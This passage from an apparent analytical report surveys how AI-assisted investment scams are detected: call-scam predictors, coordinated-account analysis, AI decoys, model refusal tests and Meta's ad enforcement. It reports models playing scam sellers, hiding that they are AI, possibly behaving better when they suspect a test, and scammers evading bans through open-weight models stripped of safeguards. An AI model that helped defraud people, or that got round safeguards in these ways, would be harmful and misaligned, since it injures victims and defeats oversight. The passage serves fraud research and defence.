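A message that looks harmless on its own may be suspicious given the messages before it. An invitation to try a new trading app is more suspicious if the sender has spent weeks posting impossible profits. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Imitation Game* that filters that check messages one at a time miss this build-up, and often cannot read text inside images.

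*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that follows a scam call step by step. The researchers used 571 South Korean cases in which callers posed as prosecutors. After each part of a conversation, the system estimates whether the call is a scam, predicts what the scammer will say next, and explains what the scammer is trying to achieve. If the caller then says roughly what the system predicted, the listener has a reason to believe the warning.

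The best version, a model small enough to run on a closed police network, classified 98 percent of test conversations correctly. Half of those conversations were honest, and false alarms made up about 1 percent of the total, so it wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the honest ones. GPT-4o, without special training, wrongly flagged about 20 percent. But if one call in a hundred were a scam, about two-thirds of the best version's warnings would be false. All the honest examples were about police summonses, so its error rate on ordinary calls could be quite different.

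Kim and colleagues then tested whether the warnings changed how suspicious people were. Participants listened to a simulated scam call in five stages and rated their suspicion at each one. One group received no warning, another received a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, and the third saw SCRIPTMIND's predictions throughout. The analysis of the single alert compared two groups of 30 people.

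At the last two stages, when the caller asked for financial information and then announced a summons, people who saw the predictions were about 0.6 standard deviations more suspicious than those who had no warning. The single alert had no significant effect when averaged over the whole call (p = 0.34). Kim and colleagues conclude that continuing guidance works better than one alert.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The average includes three stages before the single alert, when it could not have had any effect. At the last two stages, people who received it were nearly as suspicious as those who saw the predictions, with ratings of 6.00 and 5.63 compared with 6.27 and 5.73. A well-timed alert may therefore provide most of the benefit of the predictions. Participants also knew from the start that the call might be a scam, and they had no money at stake.

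Systems of this kind do not depend on whether AI wrote the messages, so better writing should not affect them much. They would still be harder to apply to a staged group than to a phone call, because the group has dozens of speakers and its first months may look like those of any other investment club. The clearest signs of fraud, such as an unfamiliar platform and a fee to withdraw money, come late.

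### Finding accounts that act alike

Looking at many accounts together can reveal a cast even when each persona is convincing alone. Real people usually differ in what they share and when they are active, so a lack of individuality across a set of accounts can be a sign of coordination, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains. Investigators of a staged group could look for several such signals:

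| Signal | What it may show | Effect of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared devices | One phone or computer controls many accounts | None |
| Synchronised timing | Several accounts are active at the same moments | Little, since timing does not depend on who writes the text |
| Similar wording | Several accounts use one script | Large for copied text, smaller for shared meaning |
| Joint membership | The same accounts keep appearing in groups together | None |
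| Absence of dissent | Nobody questions the offer | Little, since administrators can already remove critics |

None of these signals proves fraud. A family may share a computer, friends join the same groups, and an honest fan club may contain no critics. The signals are more useful in combination.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) sets out a standard way to find accounts that are suspiciously alike. Investigators choose a type of behaviour, such as sharing links, and list the links each account shared. They connect pairs of accounts by how similar their lists are, discard the weak connections, and look for clusters in what remains. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) notes that the accounts do not need to have spoken to each other. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) builds separate networks from five types of behaviour, including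 shared links, reposts and similar text.

Sharing something rare is better evidence than sharing something popular. One common method gives each item a weight of

ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 100,000 accounts, membership of a group with 100 of them would have a weight of 6.9, while membership of a group with 50,000 would have a weight of 1.1. The method multiplies these weights by how often an account used each item. If the resulting lists for two accounts are **x** and **y**, their similarity is

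**x**·**y** / (|**x**| |**y**|)

which is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

High similarity can still arise by chance, because very active accounts tend to share many of the same popular items. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, address this by randomly reassigning items to accounts, while keeping each account about as active and each item about as popular as before. They make 100,000 random comparisons for each pair of activity levels and count how many are at least as similar as the real pair. If that number is β, then

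p = (1 + β) / 100,001

A small p means chance is a poor explanation for the similarity. In a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74, but p was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the very active pair, so only the less active pair was suspicious. The researchers then multiply the p-values from hashtags, links and reposts, so that several weak signs can add up to a strong one.

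Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine state-backed influence operations. The best version had an average AUC of 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it tended to rate ordinary accounts as more suspicious than fake ones. A method that works well against one group of fake personas may therefore fail against another. The test also excluded about half of the operations' accounts because they had too little shared activity.

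### What AI-written text does to these networks

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how language models affect such methods. They added AI-written campaigns to the records of up to 195 real Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels, which mixed a few posts pushing a fictional story with ordinary news posts.

Searching for identical text detected copied campaigns perfectly, but did no better than chance when a model reworded each post. Searching for shared links or simultaneous posting also failed when campaigns lacked those features, though an operator can avoid both without AI. Shared meaning was the most durable signal. The researchers measured it with software that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so it can match posts with different wording or in different languages.

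This method worked very well against campaigns that repeated their story often. When set to catch 80 percent of the fake channels, it flagged at most 0.3 percent of real ones. It did much worse against campaigns that mentioned a vague story only occasionally. On average, at most one of the ten channels it rated most suspicious was fake. To catch 80 percent of the fake channels in the hardest campaign, it had to flag 16.6 percent of real ones. With 10 fake channels and 195 real ones, it would flag about 8 fake channels and 32 real ones.

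The method's false alarms also varied by category. In the hardest case, it flagged 30 percent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but none of the Israeli channels. Some categories contained only a few channels, so these rates are rough. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that the errors mostly affected channels that relayed the same sources. Honest investment clubs that follow the same analyst could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

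Victims may also resemble the fake members. In a simulated version of the network, 15 honest channels repeated a fake campaign's claims in each of two runs, and the detector flagged 11 of them. This is weak evidence, because the detector also flagged more than half of all the honest channels, since the AI-written ones sounded alike. But a victim who sincerely posts profits and thanks the professor would share wording and timing with the fake members around them.

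Combining text with the structure of the network seems to help. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that FraudSquad, which uses both to detect AI-written reviews, improved precision by 44 percent over earlier methods. That figure does not show how many of its flags were right. The studies of political networks and the AI monitor that Ren and colleagues simulated were also limited by their reliance on public posts.

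The same accounts appearing together in several groups may be a better signal of staging, because operators save money by reusing accounts. In the earlier example, 90 accounts cost $22.50 per target if they serve one group of 20 targets, but only about $1.13 if they serve 20 such groups. A platform that detects these repeated groupings and bans the accounts removes most of this saving, however well the personas' messages are written.

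### Using decoys to draw scammers out

Investigators can also pretend to be targets. The AI decoys in *Victim as a Service* posed as 37 invented people with profiles on Truth Social and Bluesky. Over seven weeks in mid-2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted them, and the researchers let the decoys talk to 568. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 7.8 days and 44 messages, and the longest lasted 46 days.

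The frauds in these conversations developed slowly. Scammers usually did not mention cryptocurrency addresses or payment services until around the 75th message. In 17 percent of conversations, they revealed something investigators could follow up, such as a web link, an email address or a payment account. They did so in 37 percent of conversations that moved to WhatsApp, although scammers who made the move may have been more committed.

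A person still had to approve the decoys' early exchanges, to avoid deceiving someone innocent, as well as each selfie and each move to another app. Scammers asked for selfies in about a fifth of conversations, and most conversations included questions that tested whether the target was real. Human review, as well as the cost of the language model, therefore limited how many decoys the researchers could run.

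Yao and colleagues used a similar system to investigate sellers of illicit video chats on Telegram. They searched 98 groups, identified 120 suspected sellers and contacted 53. Thirty disclosed at least one way to pay, 15 never replied, and the other eight ended the conversation early. About 42 percent of the payment details were in images, which a text filter would have missed. The researchers checked every outgoing message by hand.

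These projects reveal more about individual scammers than about groups of fake personas. In *Victim as a Service*, only 2.3 percent of conversations used social proof, while nearly 96 percent tried to make the target like the scammer. A decoy inside a staged group could record how its members support one another, which accounts appear together, and where they send the money. It would also receive messages that the platform cannot read.

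### What encryption hides

WhatsApp and some other apps use end-to-end encryption. Only the members' devices can decrypt a message, so the company that carries it cannot run a text detector or follow the conversation on its servers. *Victim as a Service* reports that scammers asked to leave the original social network in 63 percent of its conversations, most often for WhatsApp. Much of the evidence therefore moves out of the first platform's reach early in the fraud.

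The messaging company can still examine metadata, the information about an account or message other than its content. Metadata can include when accounts joined, which groups they share and how often they send messages. It is good for finding accounts that belong to the same groups and act in sync, but it cannot show what a group is promising its members. The company therefore has to judge, without reading the messages, whether a cluster of accounts is a set of fake personas or a circle of friends.

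A member can also report a group and send some of its messages to the company, which provides the missing text. False alarms are also less of a problem, because reported groups are more likely to be fraudulent. If 10 percent of reported groups were staged, the detector in the base-rate example would have a precision of 83 percent instead of 31 percent. But a staged group has few genuine members to report it, and those who trust the professor have no reason to do so until they try to withdraw their money.

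Software on the target's phone can read messages after the phone decrypts them. Kim and colleagues designed an app that would ask for consent, transcribe calls and show warnings during the conversation. Their two smallest successful models classified 91 and 94 percent of test conversations correctly, so a phone may not need a very large model. But even if the user consents, it is unclear whether the software should also analyse what everyone else in a private chat has written.

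*ORACLE* (2026) tries to anticipate scams from the sequence of things someone does in their apps. Its early signs of investment fraud include joining a private group for "exclusive investment advice" and making a small payment to test withdrawals. Its best reported setting had a hit rate of 63.8 percent and a false-alarm rate of 14.8 percent. If nearly 15 percent of people in no danger received warnings, false alarms would greatly outnumber correct warnings wherever scams were rare. Many users would probably learn to ignore the warnings, or turn the software off, before they encountered a staged group.

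## What AI companies forbid and what they catch

WhatsApp cannot read an encrypted group chat, but when a fraudster uses ChatGPT or Claude to write or translate the messages, the AI company receives the text. It can refuse the request, close the account or warn the messaging company.

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in the version dated 20 November 2026, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They do not mention fake reviews or invented personas, but they plainly cover a made-up investor who vouches for a fake platform. They do not cover such a character in a novel, so whether a user breaks the rule depends on how they use the text. OpenAI also forbids using a real person's likeness without consent in ways that could mislead people, which would cover the deepfake advertisements in the Morocoin case. Users who break the rules can lose access, and they can appeal.

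Until November 2022, developers had to register their applications with OpenAI. Since then the company has relied on automated and manual checks to find violations, so it learns what customers are doing mostly from how they use its models. The November 2026 version of its rules adds a requirement that OpenAI approve any service that gives other people direct access to its models. Apps that only use a model to power a feature are exempt. The makers of a translation tool like the one scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used could probably claim this exemption.

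Anthropic lists scams and fraud among the seven areas of harm in its September 2026 report. The company says that in each published case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared what it knew with authorities and other companies.

A request can fail at several points before anyone investigates the account. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a classifier that stops the request, a refusal the model writes, and a filter that checks the finished answer.

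### Why the requests look harmless

A user might ask for five short messages from investment club members who have had a good week. That user could be a fraudster, a scriptwriter or someone preparing a class on fraud. A request to translate a group chat from Chinese is even weaker evidence of fraud, since honest clubs also have members who speak different languages.

OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and says a meaningful share of the harmful activity it finds falls there. It therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request alone. A user who writes as six investors, pastes in replies from strangers and asks how to explain a frozen withdrawal is much easier to identify than one who asks for a single cheerful message.

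Stricter filters would also block more honest users. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that, on a set of harmless requests designed to sound harmful, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4 percent of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2 percent. The rate for everyday requests should be far lower, but a company that tried to stop all cheerful investment messages would block some honest users too.

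### How often models refuse

Early in 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models by asking for help with romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. Each conversation consisted of 12 fixed requests, two for each stage of the crime from planning to expansion. In one version the user admitted the criminal purpose, and in the other the user gave an innocent pretext for the same requests.

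Another model graded the practical usefulness of each answer from 1 to 6, where 1 was a refusal, 2 was generic information and 4 was material ready to use. Of the answers, 88.5 percent scored 1 or 2, and 5.6 percent scored 4 or more. The 88.5 percent includes generic answers as well as refusals, so it is not a refusal rate.

The innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points. It made less difference for romance scams and executive impersonation than for identity theft, where the requests were more technical. Mai and colleagues suggest that honest and dishonest requests are harder to tell apart when they concern persuasion.

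The same model sometimes refused a request in one run and answered it in another, which helps a persistent user. If a model refused 80 percent of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who asked five times would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

These were mostly tests of whether a model would give advice or prepare materials. A staged group also needs a model that will keep up a conversation. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, eight models played scammers and targets in 18,648 conversations of up to ten turns. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused at the first turn, however the instructions were worded.

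Among the remaining models, the share of conversations that broke down, mostly because of safety refusals, varied with the scammer model and the language. With GLM-4.6 as the scammer, 4 percent broke down in English and 53 percent in Chinese, the lowest and highest rates. With Grok-4, 12 percent broke down in English and 51 percent in Chinese. These figures only roughly measure how often the scammer refused, because the model playing the target could also end a conversation. But they suggest that a refusal rate measured in English may be a poor predictor of refusal rates in other languages.

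Squire got quite different results from newer models with the free-furniture scam, which she never called a scam in her instructions to the seller. The table shows how each model's 120 conversations ended.

| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
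| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 104 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 10 | 102 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 12 | 89 | 19 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 92 | 27 |

GPT-6.1 never refused, whereas earlier GPT models refused every time in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*. The wording may explain the difference, because that study's instructions openly described a scam simulation, but the models and tasks also differed.

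Opus and GPT look about equally unsafe by refusal rate alone, but the buyer paid in advance in 21 percent of Opus's conversations and 75 percent of GPT's. Opus often kept playing the seller but offered honest terms. Squire therefore recommends that tests record what happens to the other person's money.

In 472 conversations, the seller model's reasoning or messages identified the exchange as a possible scam. The buyer still paid in 133 of them. Sonnet was the seller in 65 of those, and in one its reasoning described the arrangement as legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". Models may behave better in tests than in real use. In 90 conversations, the seller's reasoning mentioned that the situation might be staged, sometimes because of an obviously fake email address.

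Squire's instructions asked the model to get money from a stranger, but a fake member of an investment group only has to sound pleased, because someone else can ask for the payment. Refusals are therefore probably rarer for this kind of work than the tests suggest, and they did not stop the dating-app studio from sending millions of messages through Claude. Targets also can't rely on asking whether they are talking to an AI, since none of the models that Gressel and colleagues tested disclosed this when instructed to pose as human.

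### What automatic filters miss

Gressel and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective, three filters that AI companies offer to developers. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 dialogues of each type, and counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
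|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary conversation | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the filters correctly flagged any romance-baiting dialogue. When the researchers read the flagged dialogues, they found that harmless remarks had triggered the filters. OpenAI's tool, for example, classified a message containing "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

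OpenAI's 18.8 percent probably results from the length of the dialogues. Each covered seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, so a filter that wrongly flagged only about one message in 1,000 to 1,700 would flag that share of dialogues.

OpenAI's and Google's tools mainly look for abusive language, which explains why they missed the tax scams too. Llama Guard 3 covers non-violent crime, and the tax scams contained threats and urgent demands. The romance-baiting dialogues ended before anyone proposed an investment, so they contained little that a message filter could flag.

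The percentages may not hold for real scams because the dialogues were synthetic, although three experts checked 40 percent of the romance-baiting ones for realism. The results are also weak evidence about the systems AI companies use to monitor their own customers, which may combine messages with account information. A staged group also differs somewhat from a romance scam. Its members talk about profits from the start, which gives a filter more signs to detect, but honest investors talk about profits too.

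Newer filters are more flexible. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares several, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the developer writes, which could describe a staged group in detail. But a better policy would not help much if the filter received only one member's congratulations, because it would need more of the group's messages to apply that description.

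Systems that follow whole conversations do better once a scam is under way. The detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) caught 126 of 128 scam conversations and wrongly flagged four of 150 honest ones. One of the two it missed was a friendly chat from an investment scam in which nobody had yet mentioned an investment, a payment or a need for secrecy. The honest examples came from general collections of dialogue, and conversations in real investment clubs would probably trigger more false alarms.

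Recognising a scam early is harder. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 177,989 reports from the public into 11,573 structured scam conversations and tested how well models could follow them. The models picked up some warning signs but struggled to track how the danger grew from turn to turn.

### How companies find the operations

Many of the operations that OpenAI has exposed revealed themselves by using ChatGPT for much more than messages to targets. The managers of "Date Bait" used it for their daily reports, and OpenAI also saw users ask for tax advice and give their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI reports that workers at a centre in Myanmar asked about the criminal penalties for online scams, and that a probably Nigerian group asked how to hide its location.

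An operation that used a model only to translate cheerful messages would leave far less evidence, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operations and those that use one company's model for everything.

OpenAI began investigating the network around Poipet in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp. It then banned the accounts and passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. In the case of the group chat translated in one block, the scammers happened to text one of OpenAI's own investigators, a coincidence similar to one the company had reported in June 2025. OpenAI does not say whether this text started the investigation, but it let the company see what the scammers did with the model's output.

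The chance that a scam operation accidentally contacts an OpenAI investigator depends heavily on how many people it contacts. Suppose OpenAI has 50 investigators among roughly 260 million American adults, and the operation picks phone numbers at random. If it texts 3.6 million people, it has about an even chance of reaching at least one investigator. The chance falls to 2 percent if it texts 100,000 people, and to about 1 in 260,000 if it recruits 20. The number of investigators is a guess, but a small operation that finds its targets through narrow advertising is much less likely to expose itself this way.

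Leads from WhatsApp are limited in a similar way. WhatsApp first has to notice the operation, and targets who trust a staged group rarely report it in time.

OpenAI's published cases probably cover only a small part of scammers' use of ChatGPT. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including hackers and political campaigns as well as scammers. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in four Southeast Asian countries, and the insiders they asked about AI all described daily use of ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because one network can span several compounds, and OpenAI may ban many accounts without writing about them.

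Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in these reports what share of misuse it catches. A company can count the operations it finds, but it has no direct way to count the ones it misses. Two companies that searched independently could estimate the total from how often they found the same operation. If one found *a* operations, the other found *b*, and *c* of these were the same, the estimated total would be

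*ab*/*c*

For example, if OpenAI found 40 scam operations and WhatsApp found 50, with 10 found by both, the estimated total would be 200, and OpenAI would have caught 20 percent. The estimate would have to exclude cases that began with a shared lead, since they increase the overlap and make the catch rate look too high. Careless operations that both companies easily find would also inflate the catch rate.

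### What the three-to-one estimate means

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. It said people use the model millions of times a month to identify and avoid scams.

This is good evidence that many people ask a chatbot about suspicious messages. When the fake members of a staged group have crowded out a friend's advice, the target could ask ChatGPT instead. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT correctly identify scams from every operation in its report. But a target who shows the model only a few friendly messages may get a less useful answer than one who also mentions the trading platform and the withdrawal fee.

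The ratio compares numbers of uses, so it does not show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. A single translated script can reach thousands of targets, while someone worried about one text message may ask about it several times. Some people presumably ask only after they have paid the scammer.

Scam uses are also harder to count than checks, because scammers hide what they are doing, while people who want to check a message usually say so. If OpenAI recognised only half of the scam uses, a measured ratio of three checks to one scam use would really be 1.5 to one. If it recognised only a third, the two uses would be equally common. The published case study doesn't explain how OpenAI made the estimate or whether it corrected for undetected scams.

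The estimate also implies that scammers used ChatGPT at least 670,000 times a month, if "millions" means at least two million checks a month and checks are at most three times as common as scam-related uses. This assumes both figures count uses the same way. One busy compound could account for thousands of these uses, so the number of scammers would be much smaller.

### Moving to another account or model

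Banned scammers often try to start again. OpenAI says large scam centres usually respond to disruption by changing some of their behaviour, probably to avoid being caught again. One operation asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, apparently because people online had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing.

Some operators move to a different company, or use several at once. OpenAI linked the political influence service that Anthropic exposed in early 2025 to a group OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, and it could do so because Anthropic had published details of the case. Without such reports, companies might not realize that they have dealt with the same group.

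A refusal may not stop an operation. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to plan a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help.

Criminals can also use somebody else's access. Anthropic describes hackers who stole an AI access key from one organisation and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The account's owner might have looked like an ordinary business customer, which makes the misuse harder to spot by checking who the customer is.

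Open-weight models offer the most lasting way around a ban, because users can run them privately and alter them. The test by Mai and colleagues included two that others had retrained to remove safeguards. These gave ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of answers, compared with 5.6 percent across all models. One supplied backstories for fake dating profiles, though its answer still included advice to be "authentic and honest". Both models were fairly small, so their remaining low scores may reflect limited ability as well as leftover safeguards.

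Not all scammers have moved to open-weight models, as the scam compounds' reliance on ChatGPT shows. But in Squire's experiment, four cheap open-weight models (DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and Nemotron) refused or warned the buyer in only one of 480 conversations. An operation that OpenAI bans can therefore switch to one of these models without losing much.

In the earlier worked example, tripling the cost of AI conversation barely changes the break-even rate. A ban does more damage if the AI company also tells WhatsApp which accounts belong to the operation, because the operation then has to replace them. If the operation also lost contact with half of its targets before anyone had paid, about 5 percent of the remaining targets, instead of 2.5 percent, would have to pay to cover the original costs.

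## What messaging platforms, app stores and banks catch

A fraud operation that switches to another model after a ban still needs companies to show its advertisements, open its accounts, carry its chats, distribute its app and move its money, and any of these companies could stop the fraud. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, often handles the first three steps. It publishes many figures about its defences, but they are less informative than they seem.

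### The scam ads that Meta removes and misses

Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). This percentage doesn't count ads that Meta missed and nobody reported. If Meta finds 92 ads itself and removes another eight after complaints, the figure is 92 percent whether it missed ten others or ten thousand. A catch rate would be the share of all submitted scam ads that Meta removed, but nobody outside Meta knows how many were submitted.

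An ad that Meta removes before anyone reports it may also have run for some time, since targets rarely report a staged group early.

Reuters obtained internal documents that give some idea of what Meta missed. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the stories, which began in November 2025. In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. According to another document, these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta also projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

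Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. According to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*, Meta director David Agranovich repeated this objection at a briefing in March 2026 and gave no figure when asked whether the company tracks its revenue from scam ads.

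The objection is plausible, and the estimate also included illegal gambling and other banned products, so it does not show that a tenth of Meta's revenue came from scams. The $7 billion covers a narrower category and was about 4 percent of revenue. It may also include revenue from some honest ads, but Meta has not published a better number.

Fifteen billion ads a day is about 5.5 trillion a year. That total includes every time an ad appears on someone's screen, while the 159 million are separate ads, so a comparison depends on how often the average scam ad appears. The table assumes that the 2024 rate continued through 2025 and, in Meta's favor, that Meta removed all 159 million ads before they ran.

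| Times each missed ad appeared | Ads missed in a year | Meta's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5 billion | 3% |
| 10,000 | 550 million | 23% |
| 100,000 | 55 million | 74% |

There is little evidence about the average, and it is not reassuring. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that reports illegal content under EU law, estimated that Meta removed 5.9 million ads after its reports in 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). The ads had a combined reach of about 2.34 billion, or roughly 400 per ad. At 400 appearances each, the catch rate would be about 1 percent. But these ads may be unusual, and reach counts each person once per ad, though they may see it several times.

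Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by checking a random sample of the ads people see. It already does something similar for other content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 percent. The report gives no such figure for scams, although Meta promises fuller data in future reports.

Instead, Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) cites a drop of more than 50 percent in user reports about scam ads over 15 months. There may have been fewer scam ads, but people also stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these reports.

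Searching Meta's public ad library doesn't give outsiders a reliable measure either. Reuters found that Meta's staff worked out which keywords Japanese regulators were using, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Stone said this wasn't misleading because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well. It did, but scam ads that used other words could stay up, so the regulators would have seen more improvement than there was.

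### Why a suspected scammer can keep advertising

Meta's systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if this probability was at least 95 percent, and charged other likely scammers more for their ads.

Suppose that leaving a scammer in place costs the company H, and banning an honest advertiser costs it B. If the probability of fraud is p, a ban is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or

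p > B/(B + H)

Requiring 95 percent certainty of fraud before banning an advertiser makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a scammer in place. That may be true for a company that loses revenue with every ban and doesn't have to repay fraud victims, but it is obviously not true for the users.

Charging suspects more could still help. Stone said that in tests of the higher prices, scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. In the earlier example, doubling the recruiting cost to $100 per target raises the break-even rate with AI from 2.5 to 3.9 percent. The increase would matter little to an operation that takes $40,000 from each victim, because its break-even rate would rise only from 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

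Recruiting may also cost much less than $50. In November 2025, Horwitz tested Meta's controls with ads that asked people if they wanted to earn 10 percent a week. He told three resellers that he wanted to run banned ads, and each set up an account for $30 or less. The ads had a planned budget of about $300, reached more than 20,000 people and brought in more than three dozen inquiries, or about $8 per inquiry. Meta's software suggested improving the ads with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

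An inquiry is only the first step in recruiting a target. Horwitz included India and Brazil because Meta's tools suggested ads would be cheaper there. But if $8 were the full cost of a target, the break-even rate with AI would be 1.3 percent.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned advertiser to return under another name. In Meta's own tests, compulsory checks in Taiwan and Singapore immediately cut scam ads by up to 29 percent. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell 96 percent over a year. Both figures could be right, since Taiwan also scanned ads with its own AI system, set up a reporting portal and threatened large fines.

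Some of that improvement made the problem worse in other countries, because when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often elsewhere. Consultants hired by Meta also found that Chinese advertisers used AI to produce fake documents in case Meta tried to verify their identities, so better AI may weaken identity checks even if it doesn't affect other defences.

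Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 percent. It says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. The target still leaves room for a lot of fraud, because a staged group needs only a few hundred dollars' worth of ads.

How much a platform catches seems to depend heavily on how much effort it puts in. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut scams, gambling and other banned content from 19 to 9 percent of the company's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said had always been temporary, and relaxed other controls. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. The rebound suggests that Meta could have stopped many of these ads with methods it already had.

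### Finding accounts without reading their messages

More convincing text and images don't help an operation if the platform examines its accounts instead of its content. In August 2026, Meta described a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and pages that posted AI-generated images and emotional religious or political messages in public groups. The operators told people who responded that they had won a prize, then asked for personal details and a fee. They claimed to be in many countries, but a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of the accounts, and Meta traced the core of the network to Nigeria.

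Meta also removed about 575,000 mass-produced accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks their creators were storing them so that scammers could later use accounts that looked old and trustworthy. A detector of AI-written messages would have had almost nothing to examine. But a program had apparently generated the accounts' Hindi names without regard for the language. Some names were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants, which Meta compares to calling someone "SSSSS KKKKK". The accounts also had unusual features at registration.

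Impossible names will probably not expose the next network, since a language model could supply 575,000 plausible Hindi names very cheaply. Signs such as shared devices are harder to remove because the operator would have to buy more equipment. These cases are good evidence that account checks can find very large networks however good the text is, but weaker evidence that they can find a staged group with 90 personas, which a few workers could run from a modest number of phones.

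Outside leads can expose smaller networks. Meta found more than 2,000 accounts promoting fake investments and other frauds after an American centre that combats fraud against older people sent it suspicious email addresses. Most of the accounts' operators were still preparing the fraud or making contact with victims, and would have taken the money on other sites. AFP's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) describes a larger case of cooperation.

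The biggest removal totals need the same caution as the ad figures. Meta removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts tied to scam centres in 2025. By comparison, it removed 1.1 billion fake accounts of all kinds from Facebook in just the last quarter of that year, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*. Software can register accounts in bulk, so a high total may mostly reflect how fast scammers create new ones.

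Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) describes a joint operation, begun on 18 May, against Southeast Asian scam networks. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups, and Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, froze more than $3 million, Starlink cut off thousands of satellite internet kits, and Thai police arrested 63 people.

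At the average price of $0.08 for a Facebook verification, 1.4 million new accounts would cost about $112,000, far less than the amount Coinbase froze. Older accounts and pages with followers are worth more, so the scammers probably lost more than that. Still, the frozen money and the arrests may have hurt them more than losing the accounts did. Meta acknowledges that pressure on the region's compounds has coincided with signs of scam operations moving elsewhere.

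### Warnings about unfamiliar groups

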